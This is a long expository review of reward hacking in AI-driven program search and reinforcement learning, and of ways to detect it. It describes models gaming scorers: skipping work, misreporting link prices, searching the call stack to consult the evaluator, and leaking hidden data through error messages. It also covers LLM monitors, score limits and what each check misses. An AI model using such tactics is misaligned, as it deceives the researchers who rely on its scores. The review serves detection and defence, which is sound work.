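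The scheduling exploit had the largest effect. Programs that used it scored about 21,000, while programs that scheduled all 300 transactions reached about 4,400. The exploit made one search strategy look five times as good as independent sampling, but after the audit that strategy's advantage was 2%.

Only 3 of the 120 scheduling runs ended this way, but researchers often report the best of several runs, and a program with a score this high would always be selected. Someone who picked 10 of the 120 runs at random and kept the highest-scoring program would have a 23% chance of getting the exploit. With 40 runs, the chance would be 71%.

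In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. A reader going down the list could have found it in the first program and would have learned nothing new from the next 68. Oved and colleagues dropped all three runs from the comparison because the exploit filled the top of the runs' archives.

To measure the damage, they re-ran programs and counted the transactions in each schedule. They went through each run in order and tracked the best score among programs that had passed this check. They re-ran a program only if its recorded score was higher, since a lower-scoring program could not be the run's best. This took about six re-runs per run instead of 200. The procedure finds the best valid program but does not show how common exploits are among the rest.

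PRISM did not need to be re-run because its logs already recorded the share of requests answered. Oved and colleagues recommend storing a number like this for every program during the search.

### A false price that survives re-running

Cloudcast is the problem of finding a cheap way to copy data from one cloud region to several others. Cloud companies charge for data that leaves a region. According to *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), the starting program sends a separate copy to each destination, while a better one might send a single copy to a cheap region and forward it from there. The scorer tests each program on ten networks and scores it by the total charge.

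Each program returns a plan that includes data about the links it uses. Oved and colleagues found that the simulator calculated the bill from this data instead of from the network it had given the program. Suppose a link costs $0.09 per gigabyte but the plan lists it at $0.01. Sending 300 gigabytes would cost $27, but the simulator would charge $3.

Such a plan still delivers the data to every destination, so it passes a delivery check. Re-running the program produces the same false bill because the simulator repeats the error. Only comparing the plan's links with the original network exposed the fault. As with Vulcan's cache rules, the scorer relied on a figure that the program supplied about itself.

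The false price also led to a believable result, raising one strategy's advantage over independent sampling from 5% to 8%. Someone reading the code might notice a line that sets a link's price instead of copying it from the network, but to see why the line matters, they would also need to know which figure the simulator uses.

The faults varied with the language model that wrote the programs. Most of the results above come from programs written by GPT-5-mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, no winning program used the scheduling exploit, but three winning Cloudcast programs misreported their prices. Auditing one model's programs may therefore miss some of a scorer's weaknesses.

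### Filtering by score

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, found a different Cloudcast exploit when they inspected programs by hand. One program, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, searched the call stack (the computer's record of the functions currently running) for functions with names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner", then tried to use them to score several plans and return the best. The task was to write an algorithm that works out a good plan from the information provided, without consulting the scorer.

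Their version of the task calculates the score as

score = 1 / (1 + cost),

with the cost in dollars. The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, and exploits typically scored above 0.015. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore discarded every program above 0.015. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a cost of $99 and a score of 0.015 to about $66, so the filter removes any program that cuts the best genuine cost by more than about a third.

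The filter misses exploits that bring a smaller gain. If a program would cost $110 without consulting the scorer and $100 with it, consulting the scorer raises its score from 0.0090 to 0.0099, well below the limit of 0.015. Sakarvadia and colleagues don't report how many exploits scored above or below that limit. They also applied the filter after the search had finished, so an exploit could already have served as a model for later programs with lower scores.

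The limit could also reject a real breakthrough. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, the search cut the average cost by 31.1% from the starting program's. Another improvement of this size would lower the cost from $99 to about $68 and raise the score to 0.0144, just under the limit, so a slightly better algorithm would be discarded as an exploit.

The gap between 0.01 and 0.015 also needs an explanation. If the simulator is correct, trying many plans on it cannot produce one cheaper than the true minimum. Either the genuine programs were far from the minimum or some of the high scores came from another fault, such as false prices, and the filter treats both cases alike.

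A score limit is safer when it rests on a proof. In the circle-packing task, a program places 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 and tries to maximize the sum of their radii. The circles may not overlap, so their total area is at most 1:

π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1.

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. The sum of the radii is therefore at most √(26/π), or about 2.877, so a limit of 3 removes only impossible results. The best packings score about 2.636, so the limit would still miss an exploit that scored 2.7 by letting the circles overlap slightly.

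### Language models as readers

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used a limit of 3 in some circle-packing runs and had a language model read the programs in others. Their system, Vesper, runs a coding agent in a folder that contains both the program and the scorer's code. After the scorer grades a new program, a separate, cheaper agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper then does not use flagged programs as starting points for later ones.

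The reader flagged an average of 16.6% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex in one setup and 7.8% in another. It flagged none of those written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. The paper doesn't report what share of the flags were correct or what share of exploits the reader missed.

The zero is hard to interpret by itself because GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini both wrote the programs and checked them. The scores offer some support for it, though. In runs without a reader, the stronger model's programs reached impossible scores above 10 billion, while the weaker model's best scores stayed below 2.636.

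Reading the programs gave no visible advantage over the simple limit. For the stronger model, the best valid scores were 2.63110 and 2.63599 with the reader, and 2.63599 in both setups with only the limit. The setup with the most flags had the lowest of these scores, possibly because the reader rejected some good programs, but two runs per setup are too few to tell.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, measured how accurately readers detect exploits. They had a language model generate records of coding sessions, some with exploits and some without, and three software engineers checked them. Of the 517 records they kept, 249 were free of exploits. They scored readers by macro F1, which penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms. The best reader, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each record alone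 and 63% when it saw several together.

Readers did better when more of the records in a group were free of exploits, presumably because the exploits then stood out. The top of an evolved population can contain few programs that are free of exploits, as in the scheduling run with 69 copies of one exploit. A developer could mix in programs from other runs to give the reader something to compare them with. However, the records were conversations rather than finished programs, and newer models may be better readers.

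Language models can also read the programs that pass behavioral tests. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports an audit of 453 graphics-processor programs that still appeared faster than the standard version after giving correct answers on ordinary inputs and on inputs that were tripled, divided by 100 or reversed in sign. Two language models read these programs, and the audit confirmed six exploits (1.3%). The reading found exploits that the tests had missed, but the figure leaves out any that both models missed.

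### Searching the records for forbidden access

Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, audited 90 runs on two tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The runs produced up to 10,800 programs. The scorer used hidden test data, but no technical barrier stopped a program from reading other files on the computer, so the team looked for programs that had accessed the scorer or the hidden data.

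Peng and colleagues audited the recorded code, outputs and model reasoning without running any programs. They searched these records for signs such as file access, references to folders on the computer and attempts to print calculated values, then reviewed every match by hand, along with what the model did next. The audit also covered 13 earlier attempts that technical failures had interrupted.

They found no successful access, although error messages revealed the scorer's location in 120 of 131 failed evaluations. No program used that location. In two runs, programs contained deliberate failures that sent information back in the error message. One of these programs simulated about 150 packing rules on its own test data and returned their rankings.

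Agents also made three attempts to reconstruct the hidden data, for example by trying different starting numbers for the random number generator. One agent claimed success, but only 1.1% of its item sizes matched the real ones. The sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, so random guessing would match about 1.2%.

An earlier experiment on discovering equations did have a breach, which began when an error message revealed the scorer's location. Later programs used that location to find and load the training data. They returned their calculations in further error messages, and the answer spread to other parts of the search. Peng and colleagues replaced the affected set of runs after shortening the error messages and adding an automatic check, which rejects programs that open files or import anything beyond two mathematics libraries. The check would probably also have stopped the Cloudcast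 program that searched the call stack, since searching the stack normally requires another import.

A search for forbidden access covers only one kind of exploit. A plan with a false price, for example, opens no files and would match none of the search patterns. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that their audit cannot rule out effects that left no trace in the records. But the final programs from their main method did well on fresh test data, which makes it less likely that they depended on the hidden data.

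### Shortcuts planted in advance

Nobody knows how many exploits an ordinary search contains, so an auditor cannot work out what share went unnoticed. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves. They gave seven coding agents tables of data and asked them to build models that predict a target value. Each agent could see its score on a public test set, but a second test set, without the shortcut, stayed hidden.

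In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as one user, and each source shifts the target by its own fixed amount. The ordinary features explain about 40% of the variation in the target, the source explains another 40%, and the rest is noise. The public test set has the same sources as the training data, so a model can look up each source's shift. The hidden test set has new sources, so the lookup fails.

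Another task plants near-copies of the test rows in the training data. The third assigns labels by coin flip, so no model can really do better than 50%.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged 1,258 runs and labeled 57.1% as reward hacking on average. They were given each run's code, history and scores on both test sets. Their labels matched on 93.6% of runs, and a third model's labels matched theirs at similar rates. Agreement was lower on the coin-flip task, at 86.4%.

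Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with people. They collected 31 human judgments, mostly on difficult runs. With unclear cases left out, each judge matched the human answer in 19 of 25. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary runs, but this sample cannot show by how much.

Both judges labeled 681 runs as reward hacking. In 409 of these, at least one judge considered the exploit directly visible in the submitted code. In the other 272, neither did, even though the judges knew which kinds of shortcut to look for.

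All 41 coin-flip cases in this group depended on the run's history. An agent can try many models and keep whichever scores best on the public test by chance. The smallest version has only 20 test rows. Random guessing gets at least 14 of them right 5.8% of the time, so an agent that tries 50 unrelated models has a 95% chance of finding one that appears at least 70% accurate. The final program will look ordinary because nothing in its code is wrong, but testing it on new data would expose the problem.

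The agents' notes were another source of evidence. In 404 of the 681 runs (59%), the agent identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. It presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 291 of these runs and expressed doubts in the other 113. An auditor could therefore find many leads by reading the notes. However, a language model sorted the notes, and it saw only runs already labeled as hacking, so the study does not show how many false alarms such a search would raise.

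What agents write also depends on their instructions. Prasad and colleagues warned the agents against shortcuts in half the runs. In matched pairs of runs where the agent submitted a shortcut both with and without the warning, the share of runs in which it expressed explicit doubts was 9.7% without the warning and 26.5% with it.

### Choosing and combining checks

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
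|---|---|---|---|
| Reading top programs by hand | Someone who knows the task and the scorer | Unexpected exploits visible in the code | Programs further down the list |
| Having a language model read every program | A reader with measured accuracy | Suspicious code in large collections | An unknown share, with some false alarms |
| Searching for patterns, then reviewing matches | Full records and a list of suspicious operations | Access to files or hidden data | Exploits that use only permitted operations |
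| Limiting the score | A proven or observed maximum | Implausibly high scores | Modest exploits; an observed limit may also remove real advances |
| Re-running and checking completeness | A program that still runs and a definition of a finished task | Skipped work | False figures that the scorer accepts again |
| Comparing the output with the original data | A trusted copy of the input | False prices | Errors in anything not compared |
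| Testing on fresh data | Data without the shortcut | Gains that do not carry over | Scorer faults that also affect the new test |

Searching a program for code that tricks tests and running the program against a stricter test are both weak checks, but together they can make a stronger one. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies programs that can trick an ordinary software test, for example with objects that count as equal to anything. Finding such code does not prove that it caused the pass, because the code may never run or the solution may be correct anyway. Failing the stricter test does not prove it either, because that test may reject a program for an unrelated reason.

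The paper therefore confirms an exploit only if a program contains a known trick, passes the ordinary test and fails the strict one. This rule reduces false alarms but misses unknown tricks, so someone still has to read the programs that pass the ordinary test and fail the strict one without containing a known trick.

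## Testing behavior in altered games: HackAtari and reading compared

Delfosse and colleagues altered Pong because a path in a decision tree had made them suspicious. Developers can also routinely test agents in altered games when nobody has read the agents' rules. HackAtari provides more than 200 altered versions of Atari games for this purpose.

An agent may score lower in an altered game simply because the game is harder, so Blüml and colleagues look for changes that leave people's scores the same or raise them. If an agent's score collapses after such a change, they conclude that it had relied on a shortcut.

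### Making a game easier

HackAtari changes a game by editing its memory, which is how it freezes the opponent in Pong. *HackAtari*, the 2024 paper on the first version, gives an example from Freeway, where a chicken crosses a ten-lane highway and earns a point for each crossing. Memory cells 77 to 86 hold the cars' colors, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive in line. Another variation stops the cars, which should make crossing trivial.

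In Kangaroo, a variation called NoDanger removes the monkeys and coconuts, so the mother kangaroo can climb to her joey undisturbed.

Finding the right cell to edit can be tricky. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, but only one controls the paddle. Editing the other has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate

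change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the player's score in the ordinary game, M′ is the score in the altered game, and R and R′ are the scores of random play in each. In Freeway, people averaged 17.7 crossings in ordinary traffic and 35.8 with the cars stopped. Random play averaged 0 and 0.5, so people improved by 99%. A network trained with PPO fell from 31 crossings to 7.6, a change of −77%.

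### How the agents did

The 2025 study covers 17 games and 32 variations, although its text also gives the number as 30. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of deep network and several object-centric agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. Every agent had trained only on the ordinary games. The table shows some of their scores on the ordinary and altered games.

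| Game | Change | People | PPO network | IMPALA network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
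| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

IMPALA was the most robust of the six networks, and its average across the variations stayed above the level of expert human players. But it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. One of the ten appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a loss under the formula because random play scored about 90 in that variation.

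It is not clear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues credit its network design in one place and its training method in another.

Making a game easier sometimes helped the agents. In StarGunner, freezing the flying enemies raised IMPALA's score from 166,881 to 878,106 and DQN's from 59,269 to 235,031.

When enemies are removed from Seaquest, rescuing divers is the main way to score. Three of the six networks scored nothing in this version, including C51, which had averaged 123,623 points in the ordinary game. This result matches what Kohler and colleagues found by reading their program, which had no rule for approaching a diver.

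### How fair the comparison with people was

Blüml and colleagues recruited players online and assigned each of them one game. The players practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the ordinary game for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. According to the appendix, 160 people finished, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text also gives a figure of 134, without explaining the difference. With 128 people, each game had only eight or nine players.

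People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but raised the reward for a robbery. In Ms. Pac-Man they fell by 37%, compared with 87% for IMPALA. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had memorized routes that did not work in the new maze, but the maze was not a simplification by the study's own standard.

Some of the conditions favored the human players. They played the altered game last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. A sample instruction page for Freeway also included a hint that the cars were stopped, which the agents didn't get. Some changes also made points easier to earn. In Asterix, replacing the main character with Obelix raised the average score of random play from 219 to 2,063.

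These problems matter more in Pong than in Freeway and Seaquest, where people improved greatly and agents' scores collapsed. In Pong, people's average score rose only from −15.2 to −12.2, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

### Agents with readable rules

SCoBots, the agents behind the Pong discovery, lost the least performance of all the agents tested, about 20% overall. Their loss was under 30% in 9 of the 15 games. They still failed many of the variations that changed how a game works rather than how it looks.

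An agent that receives a list of objects and their positions is largely unaffected when an object changes color, whether or not anyone can read its rules. Object-centric agents that chose their actions with neural networks also coped well with color changes, so the SCoBots' advantage does not show that readable rules are sounder. It is also unclear whether the SCoBots in this study were trees. Blüml and colleagues call them tree-based but describe only the object data they receive.

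The study could have tested whether reading predicts failures if someone had read each tree, written down how it might fail, and then run the altered games. Blüml and colleagues describe no such step. Delfosse and colleagues present one shortcut, in Pong, as a discovery made by inspecting an agent. They and Kohler's group had also linked readable rules to the neglect of the joey in Kangaroo and the divers in Seaquest, but had reasons to expect both faults. Most of the 15 games therefore have no published prediction to compare with the test results.

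Reading might not have predicted the failures anyway. Suppose a Freeway agent followed this invented rule:

```
if a car in the next lane is within 20 pixels:   wait
else:                                            go up
```

The rule is sensible in ordinary traffic because every car soon passes. If a car stops 15 pixels away, the chicken waits forever. To notice this, a reader or a tester has to think of asking what would happen if the cars stopped.

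### Shortcut or poor adaptation?

The invented Freeway rule uses a relevant cue, the car's distance, but it fails because the agent has never needed a rule for parked cars. Such failures are the main objection to treating every collapse in performance as proof of a shortcut.

Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to show that a network relies on a shortcut. Nobody can tell from a network's weights why it chooses an action, and saliency maps had made the Pong agents look sound. They use easier games because they accept that a drop in performance in a harder one might only reflect poor adaptation.

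But a game that is easier for people can still be unfamiliar to a network. People know that a parked car is harmless, and they can change their approach as they play, while the network's weights stay fixed during the test.

A control in the 2024 paper helps a little by comparing PPO agents trained on the ordinary game with others trained directly on the altered one.

| Altered game | Ordinary agent, ordinary game | Ordinary agent, altered game | Agent trained on the altered game |
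|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing with one arm | 91 | 2 | 82 |
| Ms. Pac-Man in another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders without shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo without dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong without barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In seven of the nine variations tested, agents trained on the altered game did about as well as agents in the ordinary game, or better. The altered games were therefore learnable, but this does not show what the original agents had relied on.

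In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the easier version scored 0, probably because they never reached a reward to learn from. A score of 0 in Kangaroo without monkeys is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, since an agent with no habits from the original game also scores 0. When the kangaroo started some episodes on a higher floor, closer to the joey, agents did learn to reach it.

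In Breakout, turning all the bricks red left the PPO network's score about the same, at 413 compared with 391. Turning only the paddle and ball red cut it to 4. The network could therefore handle some unfamiliar colors, but it depended on how the paddle and ball looked, perhaps because it used their brightness to find them.

Small details of a change to a game can also determine which agent fails. HackAtari has two Freeway variations with stopped cars, which appear to differ in where the cars stand. IMPALA scored 35 in one and 11 in the other, while MDQN scored 0.4 and 40. A developer who ran only one of these tests could easily misjudge which agent is more reliable.

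An altered game gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut when it separates two cues and leaves everything else familiar, as freezing the opponent did in Pong. A new maze or a missing enemy changes too much at once to show why an agent fails.

### When the random seed decides the cue

The results of even a well-designed test apply only to the agent tested. In the maze experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, some agents learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, the agents usually went to the gem, apparently choosing by color rather than shape.

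In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied this preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They used pure colors and a five-by-five grid without dead ends, which cut training time from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes.

They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the mazes it trains on. They then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes. With a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference. With a yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. Most agents still reached an object efficiently, so measuring their general skill would not have revealed these differences in preference.

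The explanation is that images are stored as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. If it uses the green channel, a green line looks much like the goal, while a red line is hard to see. The apparent preference for shape could therefore be a preference for one color channel, and the random seed largely determined which channel the agent used.

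Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured backgrounds with black and tested whether an agent's choice between a green and a red line predicted its choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The first choice explained 56% of the variation between agents in the second. Some agents did not fit this pattern. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and nobody knows what rule it had learned.

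In this study, behavioral tests revealed a failure and the cue that likely caused it. The researchers found the cue by changing one property at a time, without reading the networks. But developers would have to repeat the tests after every retraining, because a new seed can change the cue. They would also have to reread a tree after retraining it, since its conditions may differ.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and had a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. If a fault appears in 1 in 512 training runs, a developer who examines 20 retrained agents has a 3.8% chance of seeing it.

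### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

A developer can also compare a new policy with a trusted one, without altering the environment. Pan and colleagues proposed this in 2022 after finding that reward hacking could appear suddenly as networks grew. In four of their nine cases, the agent's behavior changed abruptly and its true reward fell sharply, so extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning.

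Their detectors run the new policy and, at regular intervals, ask what the trusted policy would do in the same state. One measures the difference with the Hellinger distance, which for a list of possible actions is

H = ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action i. Suppose a policy can tighten, loosen or keep the social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. If the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the new policy gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the distance is 0.33. Identical policies have a distance of 0. The detector averages the distances over a run or takes their range, and a high result marks the policy as suspicious.

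Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUC, the measure also used in the pneumonia studies. Here AUC measures how well a detector separates problematic policies from acceptable ones, and random guessing would score 50%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, lane changes penalized too little | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
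| Merging traffic, speed used in place of commuting time | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, acceleration or lane changes misweighted | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well on every task. Averaging the distances was barely better than guessing in the third row, where larger networks learned to hold cars on the ramp. These are early baselines, tested on only 10 to 23 policies per task. Their basic limitation is that distance alone cannot show whether a new policy differs from the trusted one because it exploits the reward or because it is better.

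### Finding when reward hacking began

A more recent method compares a model with its own earlier behavior. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model on rewards from another language model, which judged its answers against written criteria. To produce reward hacking on purpose, they gave the judge a known bias:

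reward = ordinary score + 0.5 if the answer has the favored feature.

Wang and colleagues planted one bias in each of eight training runs, and the model learned to exploit it in six. Each bias favored one feature: a set of specific words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular format. The model tended to find a bias sooner when the favored feature already appeared more often in good answers. Favored words took hold after 116 training steps in one task, while self-praise took 478.

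Because the researchers had planted the bias, they could estimate when the hacking began by finding the first step at which the biased reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the favored feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

They then gave a language-model agent the training records without the ordinary scores or any information about the bias. The agent compared answers from early and late checkpoints (saved points in training) and looked for a feature that had become more common. It then counted that feature in answers from other checkpoints and narrowed down the step at which the change began.

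The best version detected all six cases, with an average error of 20 steps. Its largest error was 82 steps, for the format bias, which emerged so gradually that the reference date could reasonably fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six cases. Self-praise in a single answer may look normal, but a steady increase in it is easier to notice.

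This comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. Real judges have several biases at once, which may be harder to separate. A shortcut that a model uses from the start would produce no contrast between early and late checkpoints.

### What each method costs

Neither HackAtari study had people read the learned rules of the agents it tested, so we can't directly compare how many faults each method finds. The effort each method requires is easier to compare.

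Once an altered game exists, testing agents on it is easy. Blüml and colleagues ran about 1,500 games for each kind of agent, or 18,000 in total, and the changes to memory barely slowed the games down. Most of the work is in preparing the test, because someone has to find the right memory cells, write each variation and check that the variation is easier for people. Paying the 160 participants who finished the study would have cost £1,120, plus up to £480 in bonuses.

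Reading requires no altered games, but it does require a readable policy, which may perform worse than a neural network. Someone who knows the task has to do the reading, and larger policies take longer to read. After retraining, that person has to read the new rules, whereas a computer can repeat the old tests overnight.

### Faults nobody anticipated

Reading has a clear advantage for finding unexpected faults, because a strange condition in a rule can lead the reader to ask a question nobody had thought of, as the comparison of paddle heights did in Pong. But this only works when the fault looks strange, and a rule such as waiting for a nearby car does not.

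Testers can find a fault without predicting it, though they still have to choose what to change in the game. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by three pixels cut the DQN network's score from 4,173 to 475, and discovering this required no theory about the shields. Developers can therefore work through a standard list of changes, such as hiding, freezing and recoloring each object. Making these three changes to each of ten objects takes 30 tests. Faults that appear only when two objects change together are harder to cover, because there are 405 ways to change two objects at once.

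A standard list also becomes less useful once developers train against it. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may eventually overfit to HackAtari's variations, in which case passing them would no longer be good evidence of a sound policy.

### Rare triggers

Reading should do best when a fault depends on a rare situation, as with the missing lava check in the retrained DistShift tree. In a short tree, the rule for a situation that arises once in a million steps takes up as much space as any other rule. This advantage applies only if the tree is the policy that will run, because a readable copy of a network may leave out rare behavior.

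Random testing is much weaker here. If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 100 episodes, a test of 30 episodes has a 74% chance of missing it, and a developer would need 299 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Even a failure that does occur may not show up in the reported score. Blüml and colleagues average only the middle half of an agent's results, so an agent that failed completely in a fifth of its games could still have a normal score, because all those failures would fall in the discarded lowest quarter. A developer looking for rare faults should examine the worst games individually.

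## Experiments on whether people notice the fault

Most of the readers in the cases so far were researchers examining their own systems, and many already suspected a fault. Controlled experiments can show what other people notice by giving one group a readable model or an explanation, giving another group something else, and comparing how many people in each group find the problem. Such experiments are scarce. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a study with users.

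### Following a rule and judging it

A person can follow a rule perfectly without seeing that it is wrong. For example, someone without the map of the grid world could follow its four-line tree but would not see the fault. Some experiments test only whether people can follow a rule. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave participants a policy for balancing a pole on a cart, in the form of a decision tree, a decision list or a simple neural network. Participants worked out what the policy would do in five situations, then rated how easy the policy was to interpret. A perfect score would not show that a participant could tell a faulty tree from a sound one, because both can be equally easy to follow.

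Gyevnar and Towers (2025) point out in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Someone who understands each action may still not recognize the goal. Gyevnar and Towers propose training several agents on different rewards in the same environment, then asking people which goal an agent is pursuing.

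### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured both skills in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. In its simplest version, the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

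Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The first experiment also tested a version that used eight features, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone with a model saw the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference between their groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of 12 more apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the selling price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model did not take into account. The table shows one ordinary apartment and the three unusual ones from the series, with the two-feature model's predictions before rounding.

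| Apartment | Model's prediction | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 925 square feet | $1,015,000 | $925,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 square feet | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1,516,000 | None (invented) |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 350 square feet | $1,140,000 | None (invented) |

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they could follow it, but they were no better at correcting its large errors. For the 726-square-foot apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, which is the opposite of what one would hope. The paper's statistics imply that the two groups differed by about $37,000 on average, a small amount beside the model's prediction of $1.5 million.

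The second experiment divided the prices by ten to match typical American homes, in case New York prices had confused people, and the gap appeared again. The table shows the gap for the same apartment in all four experiments, in standard deviations calculated from the published test results. A positive number means that people who saw the formula corrected the model less.

| Experiment | Participants | Gap |
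|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.19 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimates before seeing the model | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 4. No warning about unusual apartments | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. With a warning | 403 | 0.00 |

### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected two causes. A display full of numbers might have distracted people from the apartment itself. People who could simulate the model well had also just written down its inflated price as their guess of its prediction, which might have influenced their own estimate.

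In the third experiment, participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about the model. When they later saw its predictions and revised their estimates, showing the formula made almost no difference. Committing to an estimate first may have made them look at each apartment more carefully.

The fourth experiment no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction. The gap remained, so the guessing cannot be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people correct the model more and eliminated the gap for the 726-square-foot apartment. For the 350-square-foot apartment, the gap fell from 0.35 to 0.16 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant, but a fall of that size could be due to chance.

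A warning like this directs the reader to the case where the rule fails, which someone inspecting a new policy would have to find without help. The researchers suggest that a program could flag unusual situations automatically, but this would work only if its designers knew which kinds of unusual situations mattered.

The participants were also pricing apartments rather than looking for faults in the model, and the formula hindered them. It helped the researchers who designed the experiments, because they were looking for faults. They could see from the formula that it would add $350,000 for another bathroom even if nothing else about the apartment changed, so they chose apartments that would expose this.

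Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested laypeople with a linear formula, so their experiments don't show how well experts would do with a decision tree. They note that results might differ for rule lists, data scientists and domain experts. The formula's length also seemed to matter. In the first two experiments, among the groups with a model, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

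### Identifying the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers and colleagues carried out the test that Gyevnar and Towers had proposed. They trained four neural agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One agent earned a point for each dot it ate. Another earned points for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make vulnerable. The third earned a reward for each step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for each step, so its best policy was to die quickly.

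One hundred online participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals they thought the agent had. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
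| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

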